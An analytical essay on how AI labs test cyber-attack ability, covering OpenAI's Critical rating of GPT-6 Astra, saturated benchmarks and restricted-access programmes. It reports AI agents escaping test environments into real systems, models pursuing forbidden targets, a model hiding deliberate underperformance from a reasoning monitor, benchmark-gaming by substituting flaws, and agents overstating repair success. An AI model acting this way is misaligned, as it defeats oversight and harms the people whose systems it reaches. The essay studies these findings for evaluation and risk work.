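On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It made the designation on September 1, released the model on September 3, and published most of the evidence that day in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

In the automated tests, which came first, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench and beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, by 42.4% to 30.3% on ExploitGym. It also did better on SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. But exploiting a flaw someone else has found, or reverse engineering a program, does not meet either of OpenAI's conditions for Critical, which concern unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems, or new strategies for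 attacking hardened targets.

OpenAI's experts therefore tested Astra on real software. They gave it the source code of a widely used browser, some common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to find unknown flaws and break in. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate session on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

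These sessions are much closer to the first condition than any benchmark score is, because the flaws were unknown, the targets were hardened and nobody guided the work. It is less clear that they satisfy the word "many", since OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system. It says the software it tested "included" them, so there may have been more. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes these results in the plural, as exploits for "hardened browsers" and "hardened operating-systems".

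The card also has less clear-cut results from Irregular, the testing contractor. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may have given the model less time or fewer helpers than OpenAI's experts did, or the two companies may mean different things by "hardened", but the card doesn't settle this.

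The Critical designation arguably depends heavily on a few sessions run by OpenAI's own staff, with the product names withheld because the flaws may still be unpatched. That reliance would be more worrying if OpenAI had used the sessions to declare Astra safe. When the evidence is this close to the threshold, wrongly calling the model Critical is a more cautious mistake than wrongly clearing it.

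One of OpenAI's findings makes future low scores harder to trust. Its researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose in a quiz about dangerous knowledge, and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it held back on the cyber tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform. A model might therefore have the skill despite a low score, though a high score would still show that it does.

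### What OpenAI delayed

To meet its rules for developing a Critical model, OpenAI encrypted its copies of Astra, monitored every internal use in which the model could operate tools, and made it pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. OpenAI also stopped any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

It is harder to say how much delay the designation itself caused, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI says that incident led it to pause some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer while it set stricter requirements for the systems they would run on. The large run it had paused restarted on August 28, but some smaller experiments were still on hold in September.

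When OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical, the big run had already been going for four days and the release was two days away. The August warning and the Hugging Face incident caused the delay, though OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed. A benchmark score alone might not have stopped anything.

Even so, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes OpenAI's commitment as possibly the first by a leading AI developer to slow one of its own models over cyber concerns. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but dropped the promise in February 2026. It argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections.

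### What a buyer and a risk assessor need from a test

A bank choosing between two models needs them to be tested under the same conditions. If one model had two hours for each task and the other had six, the bank learns little from the difference in their scores. The exact scores matter less to the bank. They could be 20% and 30% or 60% and 70%, provided the better model ranks first and is the one the bank can buy.

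Google's page shows how unequal test conditions can change how models rank. On a programming test called SWE-sweep, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.2 Sol 10.1% to 8.3% when each model ran in its maker's own harness. When all the models ran in the same simple harness, Opus 5.5 lost 3.6% to 11.6%. Google's own Gemini 4 Neon came first both times, but its score fell from 39.0% to 12.8% in the shared harness.

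A risk assessor cares less about a fair comparison between models than about the most that a determined user could get out of one. In an earlier version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind said it would try to give models a suitable harness and other aids during tests. Developers may also allow many attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a developer that counted a hacking puzzle as solved if any of 12 tries succeeded. On SRE-Bench, allowing four tries instead of one raised Astra's score from 88.0% to 99.2%.

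Astra needed 29 hours for its first success in the browser session, so a test with a six-hour limit would have recorded a failure.

A risk decision and a launch page can call for different test conditions, as OpenAI's use of ExploitGym shows. OpenAI removed the test's six-hour limit for Astra and Sol to measure their full abilities, which is the right choice for a risk decision. But the launch page lists those scores beside scores for Claude models, and OpenAI mentions lifting the limit only for its own models. It says its models are fast enough that the change has little effect, which may well be true.

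A risk decision also needs a threshold. In the biology part of the Astra card, OpenAI gives one for each main test. On a test of laboratory procedures, for example, the threshold is 54%, the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. The cyber part has no thresholds. Nobody has said what ExploitGym score would make a model Critical, so the 42.4% score can support the decision but isn't enough to settle it.

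The overall percentage also doesn't show which flaws a model can exploit. Wang and colleagues regard success on the Linux kernel as an especially important sign of advanced skill, but more than half the items are flaws in ordinary programs (502 of 869 in the version OpenAI used). A model could reach 54.8% by solving 476 of these and nothing in a browser engine or the kernel. A real model is unlikely to be so lopsided, but in the original study GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many kernel items as Mythos Preview while solving fewer items overall.

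Finally, developers have to connect the score to harm. Google DeepMind starts from the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and works back to the smallest set of abilities needed, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. OpenAI considers three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It asks whether Astra reduces the skill, time or money each would take, but the card gives no estimates. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers must also weigh the benefits to defenders. An ExploitGym score helps very little with these assessments.

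### Whether scores have really tripled

In the original ExploitGym study, published in May, Mythos Preview came first with 157 of 898 items, or 17.5%. Five months later, Google reported 54.8% for Carbon. These scores would show that the best models had become three times as good at writing exploits only if the tests were the same.

| | Mythos Preview (May) | Astra (September) | Carbon (October) |
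|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 17.5% | 42.4% | 54.8% |
| Number of items | 898 | 869 | Not given |
| Time limit per item | 2 hours | None, but a limit on the amount of output | Not given |
| The target's general defences | Off | Not given | Not given |
| Harness | Claude Code | Not given | Not given |

The test conditions for Astra clearly differ from those in the original study, and Google's table doesn't give the conditions for Carbon. Whether defences were on could matter most. Mythos Preview's score in May fell to 5% with defences on, so if Google's test had them on, Carbon's score would be far more alarming than it looks. They were probably off, as in the original study's main results.

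The other differences seem too small to explain the rise. Even if Mythos Preview had failed all 29 missing items, removing them would lift its score only to 18.1%. The extra running time matters more. In two hours, all the models together solved 190 items, and the six-hour runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 added 49 more. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from the extra hours, so Mythos Preview probably solved nearly all of the 49. If it also solved the same items it had solved in two hours, its six-hour score would be at least 23%.

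The remaining gap below 42.4% is still large, and most of it is probably real progress. The size of that progress is uncertain because OpenAI also used a revised test, which keeps the agent offline and stops it from installing extra software. These restrictions should make cheating harder and might also hinder legitimate work.

Comparisons between one company's models are more reliable than comparisons across companies. OpenAI lifted the time limit for both Sol and Astra, so the rise from Sol's 30.3% to Astra's 42.4% is good evidence that Astra is better. The rise from Argon's 42.0% to Carbon's 54.8% is probably good evidence that Carbon is better, if Google tested both the same way.

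Carbon's lead over Astra is less certain. Google's figure for Astra matches the one OpenAI published, so Google probably copied it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* used rivals' own reported scores unless otherwise stated. If Google did the same here, the table compares Google's test of Carbon with OpenAI's test of Astra. The 12-point lead might still hold if both models were tested the same way.

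I would be less surprised to see the lead on SEC-bench Pro disappear.

That lead is only 2.8 points, and Google again uses OpenAI's published figure for Astra. OpenAI used the May version of the test, which has no Linux items, and added an AI agent to the grading because it found the public grader unreliable. Google's table doesn't list the test version or grader used for Carbon's score.

Limits can also change the gap between two models from the same company. The commentator Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that on Anthropic's exploit tests, Opus 5 stays close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but falls behind at six hours. OpenAI gives a similar example in a note to its launch page. On its newer version of ExploitBench, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, a ratio of about seven. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which lowers the ratio to about 3.4.

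### Similar scores, different decisions

In Google's table, Argon's ExploitGym score is within half a point of Astra's. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Google sells Argon to subscribers, with safeguards, and doesn't say on the page that lists the score whether Argon has reached Google's own cyber threshold. The same is true of Carbon, which scored higher than both.

Google did give its position on an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. It later solved just 12 of the 898 items in the original ExploitGym study. A model can therefore reach Google's alert threshold while doing very badly on the test that Google now uses to advertise Carbon. The two results are compatible because an alert should come early, but outsiders can't use ExploitGym to guess what Google will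 decide.

Anthropic uses the same tests, although its main policy has no cyber threshold. It reports results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and three other cyber tests in the system card for Claude Opus 5, and says it did not specifically train the model for cyber tasks. On one of these tests, Opus 5 found flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presented this as deliberate and that the company blocks Opus 5 from generating exploits. The scores help explain which safeguards a model has, but they cannot show that it has crossed a threshold, because the main policy does not set one.

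### Whether a shared score keeps developers honest

A good argument for using the same score for both purposes is that it discourages developers from misstating their models' hacking skill in either direction. Exaggerating the skill may win customers, but it also brings the model closer to a threshold that triggers delays and restrictions. A developer can avoid these by understating the skill, but it then loses customers to its rivals.

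Some economists have proposed a property tax on this principle. Owners declare what their property is worth, pay tax on that amount, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. The tax works only if owners have to sell the same property they valued.

OpenAI's case does not meet that condition. The launch page and the risk decision use the same ExploitGym test, but neither describes the product most customers got. In its September 1 post, OpenAI says the Astra results shown reflect Daybreak Blue, its access for vetted defenders, and "not the default production configuration". On the launch page, OpenAI says it tested Astra on ExploitBench and ExploitGym "without production safeguards". The two descriptions don't quite agree, because Daybreak Blue still blocks some requests.

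When OpenAI asked Astra to write exploits that prove a flaw is real, the default version completed 2.4% of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. A company that bought ordinary access because of Astra's exploit scores would have found that the model refused nearly all such work.

Testing without safeguards is right for the risk decision, and OpenAI tells buyers on the same page that the public version will refuse to write exploits. But the arrangement weakens the argument, because OpenAI can advertise the unrestricted model's skill while selling most customers a restricted one, so it doesn't have to choose between a high score and a cautious release.

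OpenAI's table also credits a rival's product with the score of a version that has fewer safeguards. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym, but a note explains that the score comes from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. According to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026), Anthropic expected to redirect exploit generation from Fable 5.1 to its Opus models. A buyer who read only the column headings would be comparing two products without knowing that both would decline the task.

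The argument also assumes that a low score loses a developer customers. Opus 5 is a counterexample, because Anthropic could present weak exploitation as a safety feature of a cheaper model that still finds flaws well. Developers can also keep a low score from losing them sales by leaving the test off the launch page. Google's table for Neon, a newer model than Carbon, replaces ExploitGym with WebExploitBench, on which Neon beats Opus 5.5 by 51.3% to 37.1%. The table for another model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, has no cyber tests. Google may have had good reasons for both choices.

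A high score also doesn't reliably bring duties, because the company that would have to carry them out decides whether they apply. Duties that a company accepts do constrain it. OpenAI held back training runs and warned customers that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The argument is more convincing about effort than about honesty, since wanting to advertise a high score encourages developers to test thoroughly. Developers could also make the score a check on their sales claims by publishing next to it a second score for the version ordinary customers can buy.

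## How competition wears out and distorts the tests

A second score for the public version would help buyers only while the test still distinguished between strong models. ExploitBench, which grades how far an agent gets in exploiting known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, did so for less than four months.

### ExploitBench reaches its ceiling

When Lee and Brumley published the test in May 2026, no model came near a perfect score. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 capabilities on the public leaderboard and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 Sol and said it was competitive with Mythos Preview on the test while producing about a third as much output. In September, OpenAI's launch table for Astra listed Claude Opus 5 at 70%, Sol at 78.5% and Astra at 100%. OpenAI had adjusted its scoring in a way that raised results slightly, but not by enough to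 explain the increase.

Astra got its perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. A buyer therefore can't learn from ExploitBench whether a cheaper setting would do worse, and a risk assessor can't learn how far Astra's skill extends beyond the hardest item.

Older tests had already become saturated. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench and its own capture-the-flag exercises, which it had used to decide whether to rate models High. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, although the best agents had solved only about 20% of it in 2025. The research group Epoch AI noted in June that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their ceilings, which hid a large gap in exploitation skill that ExploitBench and ExploitGym then revealed. By the autumn, ExploitBench, which had helped solve the saturation problem in the spring,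 had the same problem.

Demand for security products is probably not the main reason tests wear out. Few customers buy research mathematics, yet in the same launch table Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But competition could make a test wear out sooner, because if a developer trained a model with ExploitBench's grader, the model's score would partly measure practice.

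How quickly a test saturates also depends on how developers count successes. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts, so a model could score 100% while failing four of every five attempts. Anthropic also counts individual runs. Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. In half of those 410 runs, the harness prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. The 54% isn't comparable with Astra's score, but a per-run count leaves more room for improvement. It would also be more useful to buyers, who pay for failed attempts too.

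Part of a test can stop separating models before the rest does. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model looks for an unknown flaw in fully patched open-source software and then tries to exploit it. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5, so the search for flaws no longer separates them. But Mythos 5.1 reached the top exploitation grade on only 17 of roughly 830 targets, ahead of 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

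### Remembered flaws and recent ones

OpenAI concluded that Astra's exposure to old flaws may have inflated its perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to run its own code. ExploitBench gave full credit because its grader checks whether the agent ran its own code, not which flaw it used. OpenAI gives only one example, so the size of the effect is unknown.

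ExploitGym uses an AI judge to reject substitutions of this kind, but this creates other problems. For example, when Anthropic ran ExploitGym for the Mythos 5.1 card, the model being tested was also the judge.

To reduce the role of memory, OpenAI built a private version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it. Memory does not necessarily explain the other 61 points, because OpenAI changed more than the age of the flaws. The new set also covers official Chrome releases, whereas ExploitBench tests the engine on its own. OpenAI says in a note to the launch table that some of the flaws may not allow a model to run its own code, so the highest possible score may be below 100%. The scoring also seems to differ. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the score must average several attempts or include partial credit.

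A comparison with Sol is more informative. Astra led Sol by 21.5 points on the old flaws and by 33.5 points on the recent ones, or 27.5 if we use Sol's better result from runs with fewer limits. If Astra's lead came mainly from memory, it should have shrunk on the recent flaws, which Astra could not have read about. The comparison is imperfect because Astra could not score above 100% on the old flaws, which limited its possible lead there. Still, the results fit a real improvement much better than they fit memorisation.

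Astra also found two zero-days during this test and used them in its exploits. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers. These zero-days may matter more to a risk assessor than the score, because the test was meant to cover known flaws and OpenAI's first condition for Critical concerns unknown ones.

OpenAI published the number of flaws, their severity, the three-month period they came from and the scores of its own two models. It kept the set internal, and its launch table has no results from other companies' models, so an outsider can't repeat the test or find out whether Claude or Gemini would have done better. OpenAI gave even less detail about another internal test, Sandbox Bench, whose 22 challenges resemble software that the company uses to contain its agents. All but one of the flaws in these challenges were zero-days, so OpenAI withheld the names of the affected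 programs. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and Sol on one.

Secrecy was reasonable in both cases, but it won't keep the ExploitBench replacement useful for long. The flaws from June to August 2026 are public, and a later model may well train on articles about them. OpenAI could build a new set for each model, but then the scores of successive models would come from different tests.

A test can also stop being difficult without being contaminated. SRE-Bench uses 19 programs that its builders wrote privately, so the answers should not be in anyone's training data. Astra scored 88.0% the first time the test appeared in an OpenAI system card.

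### Whether repairs survive a second attack

Contamination can inflate a model's scores for repairing flaws as well as for exploiting them, because the official fix for an old flaw is usually public. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* by testing agents on flaws with no published explanation or fix. Of the five pieces of software they used, four contained flaws they had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. They built the fifth case themselves.

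An agent had three hours either to exploit a flaw or to repair it without breaking the program's features. Programs marked the work from 0 to 1, with partial credit. These are the average scores for six of the seven combinations of model and harness:

| Model | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
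| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

No model did well at repair. Attack scores were higher than repair scores on three of the five pieces of software and lower on the other two, so the study doesn't show that AI generally favours attackers. The two sets of scores also use different scales, and each average is based on only nine or ten comparisons.

The researchers also tested three older models on 209 published flaws, and success rates were much higher. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. Contamination may explain some of the difference, but Heldt and colleagues caution that the two parts of the study also used different models, tasks and scoring.

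The more important finding for a buyer is that a repair can stop the original attack and still let another succeed. Suppose an agent fixes the dental clinics' booking program so that patients can no longer open each other's appointments, but the page for invoices has the same missing check. Many tests would count the repair as a success because the original attack now fails. Heldt and colleagues also tried other exploits at 524 points in the defenders' work where the original exploit had stopped working, and another exploit succeeded at 92 of them, or 18%. At some of these points the repair was only half-finished, so the rate for finished repairs could be lower.

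In a second experiment, attacking and defending agents took turns on the same software, and the attacker could read each new patch. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds and lost 115 of them. But a defender also lost if its patch broke the program, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. The result shows that defenders rarely produced a sound repair, but not how often attackers got around a patch.

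The agents' own reports were also unreliable. Agents claimed complete success in 12 of the scored repairs on unpublished flaws, but nine of those 12 received less than full marks. Detailed instructions for self-review did no better than general ones in eight of nine comparisons.

This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that AI tools fix software. Codex Security and CodeMender may check patches more carefully than the agents in this study did. But when a seller reports what share of its patches were correct, the buyer should ask whether anyone tried a second attack. CWE-bench comes closer to the right standard than a test that reruns one crashing input, because the agent has to block all of the researchers' attacks.

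Unpublished flaws are good test material, but testers can't responsibly keep them for long. Keeping a flaw secret to protect a test leaves it unpatched in software that people use, and once the maker fixes it, the answer may become public. Heldt and colleagues ran their experiment between reporting the flaws and the patch. They released anonymised results, which let others recheck the arithmetic, but withheld the code, exploits and patches needed to rerun the experiment.

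### Cheating, containment and the pause in outside testing

During several cyber tests in 2026, AI agents went beyond the exercise and reached the systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23 and did not let outsiders resume testing its unreleased models until it had new rules for them.

Saturation may make such behaviour more likely. As models master the existing tasks, test builders look for harder ones, and some of these turn out to be impossible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way to succeed.

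OpenAI tested this tendency by placing forbidden targets near ExploitGym's hardest tasks. With its production safeguards off, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. (The launch page, two days later, gave 48.2% for Sol.) This is encouraging for Astra's scores, since an agent that breaks into surrounding systems isn't showing the skill being tested. But OpenAI warns that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, which limits what good behaviour in a test can show.

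The problem may start in training. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing practice tasks faster than its systems could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including ways to cheat. Its researchers later trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations this model attacked systems outside its assignment. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company suspects that remaining faults in its training tasks contributed to the real incidents but doesn't think they were the only cause.

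By August 31, Anthropic had resumed outside cyber tests, less than six weeks after stopping them. For part of that time, outsiders could not produce new evidence about the hacking skill of its unreleased models. The new rules may have a longer effect. Under them, testers should by default work in a sealed environment without internet access, confirm that it is sealed before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor each run as it happens. A contractor like Irregular can build these precautions into its business, but a university group may struggle to pay for them.

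The day after that announcement, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The cyber chapter of its system card covers four tests of hacking skill, all run by Anthropic. The outside testers described in the chapter examined only the safeguards. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get the model before release. The newspaper called this a first for a major model and said comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic has not given a reason, so there is no basis for attributing the institute's lack of access to the incidents.

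Outside testing continued elsewhere in the industry. The British institute and Irregular both tested Astra before its release, and Irregular said its test environments had no public internet access. Brundage, whose work on auditing proposes standard terms for access, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". TNW quotes another critic who wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. As long as access is voluntary, two rival models released in the same week can have very different amounts of outside evidence.

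Better containment also makes tests less realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters to learn what they could do in an attacker's hands. Its agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A sealed environment would have been safer, but real attackers can look things up and download tools. If developers move most tests offline, they should treat the scores as somewhat low estimates of what a model could do for a criminal.

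### Why few tests cover stealth and persistence

In a serious intrusion, the attacker has to exploit a flaw, avoid detection, keep access after the owner restarts or updates machines, and move through a network while people try to stop them. Tests cover exploitation much better than the other three abilities.

OpenAI's six automated tests for Astra all concern finding flaws, exploiting them or working out how a program functions, so they bear mostly on the first condition for Critical. OpenAI relied more on outside tests and expert judgement for the second condition, which is carrying out a new strategy against a hardened target from start to finish. There is a similar gap between Anthropic's compliance framework and its tests. The framework's higher tier of cyber risk describes a model that conducts whole operations by itself, with "novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence",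 but none of the four capability tests in Mythos 5.1's card measures persistence. Anthropic placed the model in the lower tier and said it was getting closer to the higher one.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers more of an attack. These are average success rates:

| Skill tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
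| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Evasion was the only skill that barely improved. One explanation is that developers train models for the skills that customers buy and launch pages advertise, which don't include evasion. But the last three rows come from only 22 challenges in total, so a few unusually hard ones could account for the evasion result.

The commercial explanation for the gap is plausible. A company that orders a penetration test has agreed to the attack, so the tester may have little need to hide. In the university trial, the IT staff let through actions they would normally have blocked. Most customers also want a list of flaws within days, and a tool that can stay hidden in their network for three months would not give them a better list.

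Governments have a reason to test what customers don't pay for, and the British institute, AISI, uses simulated networks to test long attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack on a company, in three of ten attempts. It didn't complete the attack on an industrial control system, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems on the way, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Finishing all 32 steps also doesn't show that the model could do so unnoticed.

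A simpler explanation for the gap is that crashes and hidden strings are easy to score. Lee and Brumley wanted a program to do all their grading because they considered AI judges biased and inaccurate. To score evasion, a tester needs something to evade, such as antivirus software or a team watching the network, and the result depends on how good that defence is. A score may no longer mean much after the antivirus maker updates its product. Persistence takes time to test, and a defended network needs paid defenders.

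Tests of repair help distinguish the two explanations. Customers clearly want repairs, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell tools that suggest them. If buyers determined what gets tested, tests of repair should be as common and well developed as tests of attack. Yet none of the six automated tests in Astra's system card or the four in Mythos 5.1's scores a patch. Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, complains that the cyber tests Anthropic highlighted at Fable 5's launch mostly measure the ability to reproduce flaws and carry out attacks. On Endor Labs' own test of repair, Fable 5 passed the checks for working features on 59.8% of tasks but the security checks on only 19.0%. Endor Labs has an interest in that result, and Fable 5's safeguards may have sent some of the work to a weaker model, but the two system cards support the complaint that tests neglect repair.

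Ease of scoring accounts for both gaps, so it probably explains more than demand does about which tests researchers build. Repair is hard to score because, as Heldt and colleagues found, a patch can stop one attack and fail against the next. Demand may have more influence on which results companies put on their launch pages, and it has begun to bring repair scores onto them, since Google now advertises its models' results on CWE-bench. No comparable group of customers is asking for evasion scores. Irregular's results show that a well-funded tester can measure evasion anyway, though so far the public has seen only an average over undisclosed tasks.

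## How a finding of danger becomes a restricted product

Suppose the company behind the dental clinics' booking program asks a public Claude model to prove that one patient can copy another's records. The proof would be a short attack script that a thief could also ask for, so Anthropic's safeguards may block the request. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

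These refusals follow from the risk finding, but they also stop people who have permission to attack. A finding of danger therefore creates both a restriction and a group of customers who need an exception to it. Trusted-access programmes offer that exception.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its launch page from April, Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available and would test new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model. In a footnote, it promised a verification programme for security professionals whose legitimate work those safeguards would affect.

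### From fifty organisations to three tiers

Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defensive work on their own code and on open-source software.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the selection with Anthropic's estimate that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce model, but a company that makes booking software for 3,000 dental clinics would fall far short of that figure. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers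 to need such a model eventually.

On October 6, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers, which cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. These are the main terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
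| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | All paid plans | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The booking company could apply for Defense Access and use it to check flaws in its own systems. A firm paid to attack its customers' systems would need Red Team Access, which requires proof such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE register. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

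New applicants for Specialized Access must show what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier. They joined to do defensive work, and Anthropic says most defenders of critical infrastructure do not need Specialized Access, so the early members seem to have kept access that new applicants must justify.

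Anthropic also tested how much each tier unlocks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 50 tasks of CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private test:

| Version of Opus 5.5 | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| Public | 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 |
| Red Team Access | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. A buyer can learn more from these results than from most launch pages, which give only the unrestricted score. A penetration-testing firm knows that the safeguards will not reduce the model's performance on this kind of work, and a hospital's security team knows that Defense Access will not give it an automated attacker. However, the public model blocked every task at the first prompt, so the test provides little evidence about whether users could get around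 the safeguards by rephrasing their requests.

### Money and monitoring

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote. One run of the model on ExploitBench cost about $204, so $100 million would pay for roughly 490,000 such runs. Anthropic values the credits at its own prices, so the commitment probably cost it less than $100 million.

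For a time, Anthropic described the verification programme as free. Customers still pay for the model, and those on the cheapest paid plan must buy extra credits to use Mythos. Anthropic gave no revenue figure for Glasswing in its May and June updates, when many partners were probably still using their free allowance. In August, it added a $35 million fund, again in usage credits, to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

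Customers normally accept more monitoring in exchange for fewer safeguards. Anthropic keeps their data to check for misuse and requires precautions such as replacing access keys every seven days. Red Team customers must also run background checks on staff and control which outside addresses their systems can reach.

An organisation already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can also use the programme internally without retention. Only exempt organisations can join at present on Bedrock, an Amazon service for running AI models, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of safety alerts that the programme otherwise requires. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data on infrastructure they control. Until then, it will have the least evidence of misuse from exempt customers, including some of those it trusts most.

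OpenAI's counterparts are Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. In May, The Hacker News (2026) compared Anthropic's programme to Daybreak, which let defenders use a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. Daybreak now has Blue and Red levels. In security, blue teams defend systems and red teams carry out authorised attacks, so the names suggest a division like the one between Anthropic's first two tiers.

OpenAI and Anthropic may restrict exploit development differently. Daybreak Blue completed most of the exploit-writing tasks in OpenAI's test, while Anthropic allows Defense customers to validate flaws but puts exploit development under Red Team Access. A security team comparing the two offers would have to test both on its own work, since the labels don't show what each model will do.

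Google's programme is called Fairwind, and the company likewise keeps its specialised cyber models for vetted users.

### What 129,000 flaws amount to

Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic, and the company's own scans of open-source software had found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical.

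The figure for Glasswing comes from a survey of some partners. A company has little reason to invent flaws in its own products, so this is better evidence than a model's own reports. But outsiders cannot check the answers, and partners may define "verified" differently.

Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because many partners are missing from the survey. That would be reasonable if the missing partners had found about as many flaws as the others, but partners with little to report may be less likely to answer a survey.

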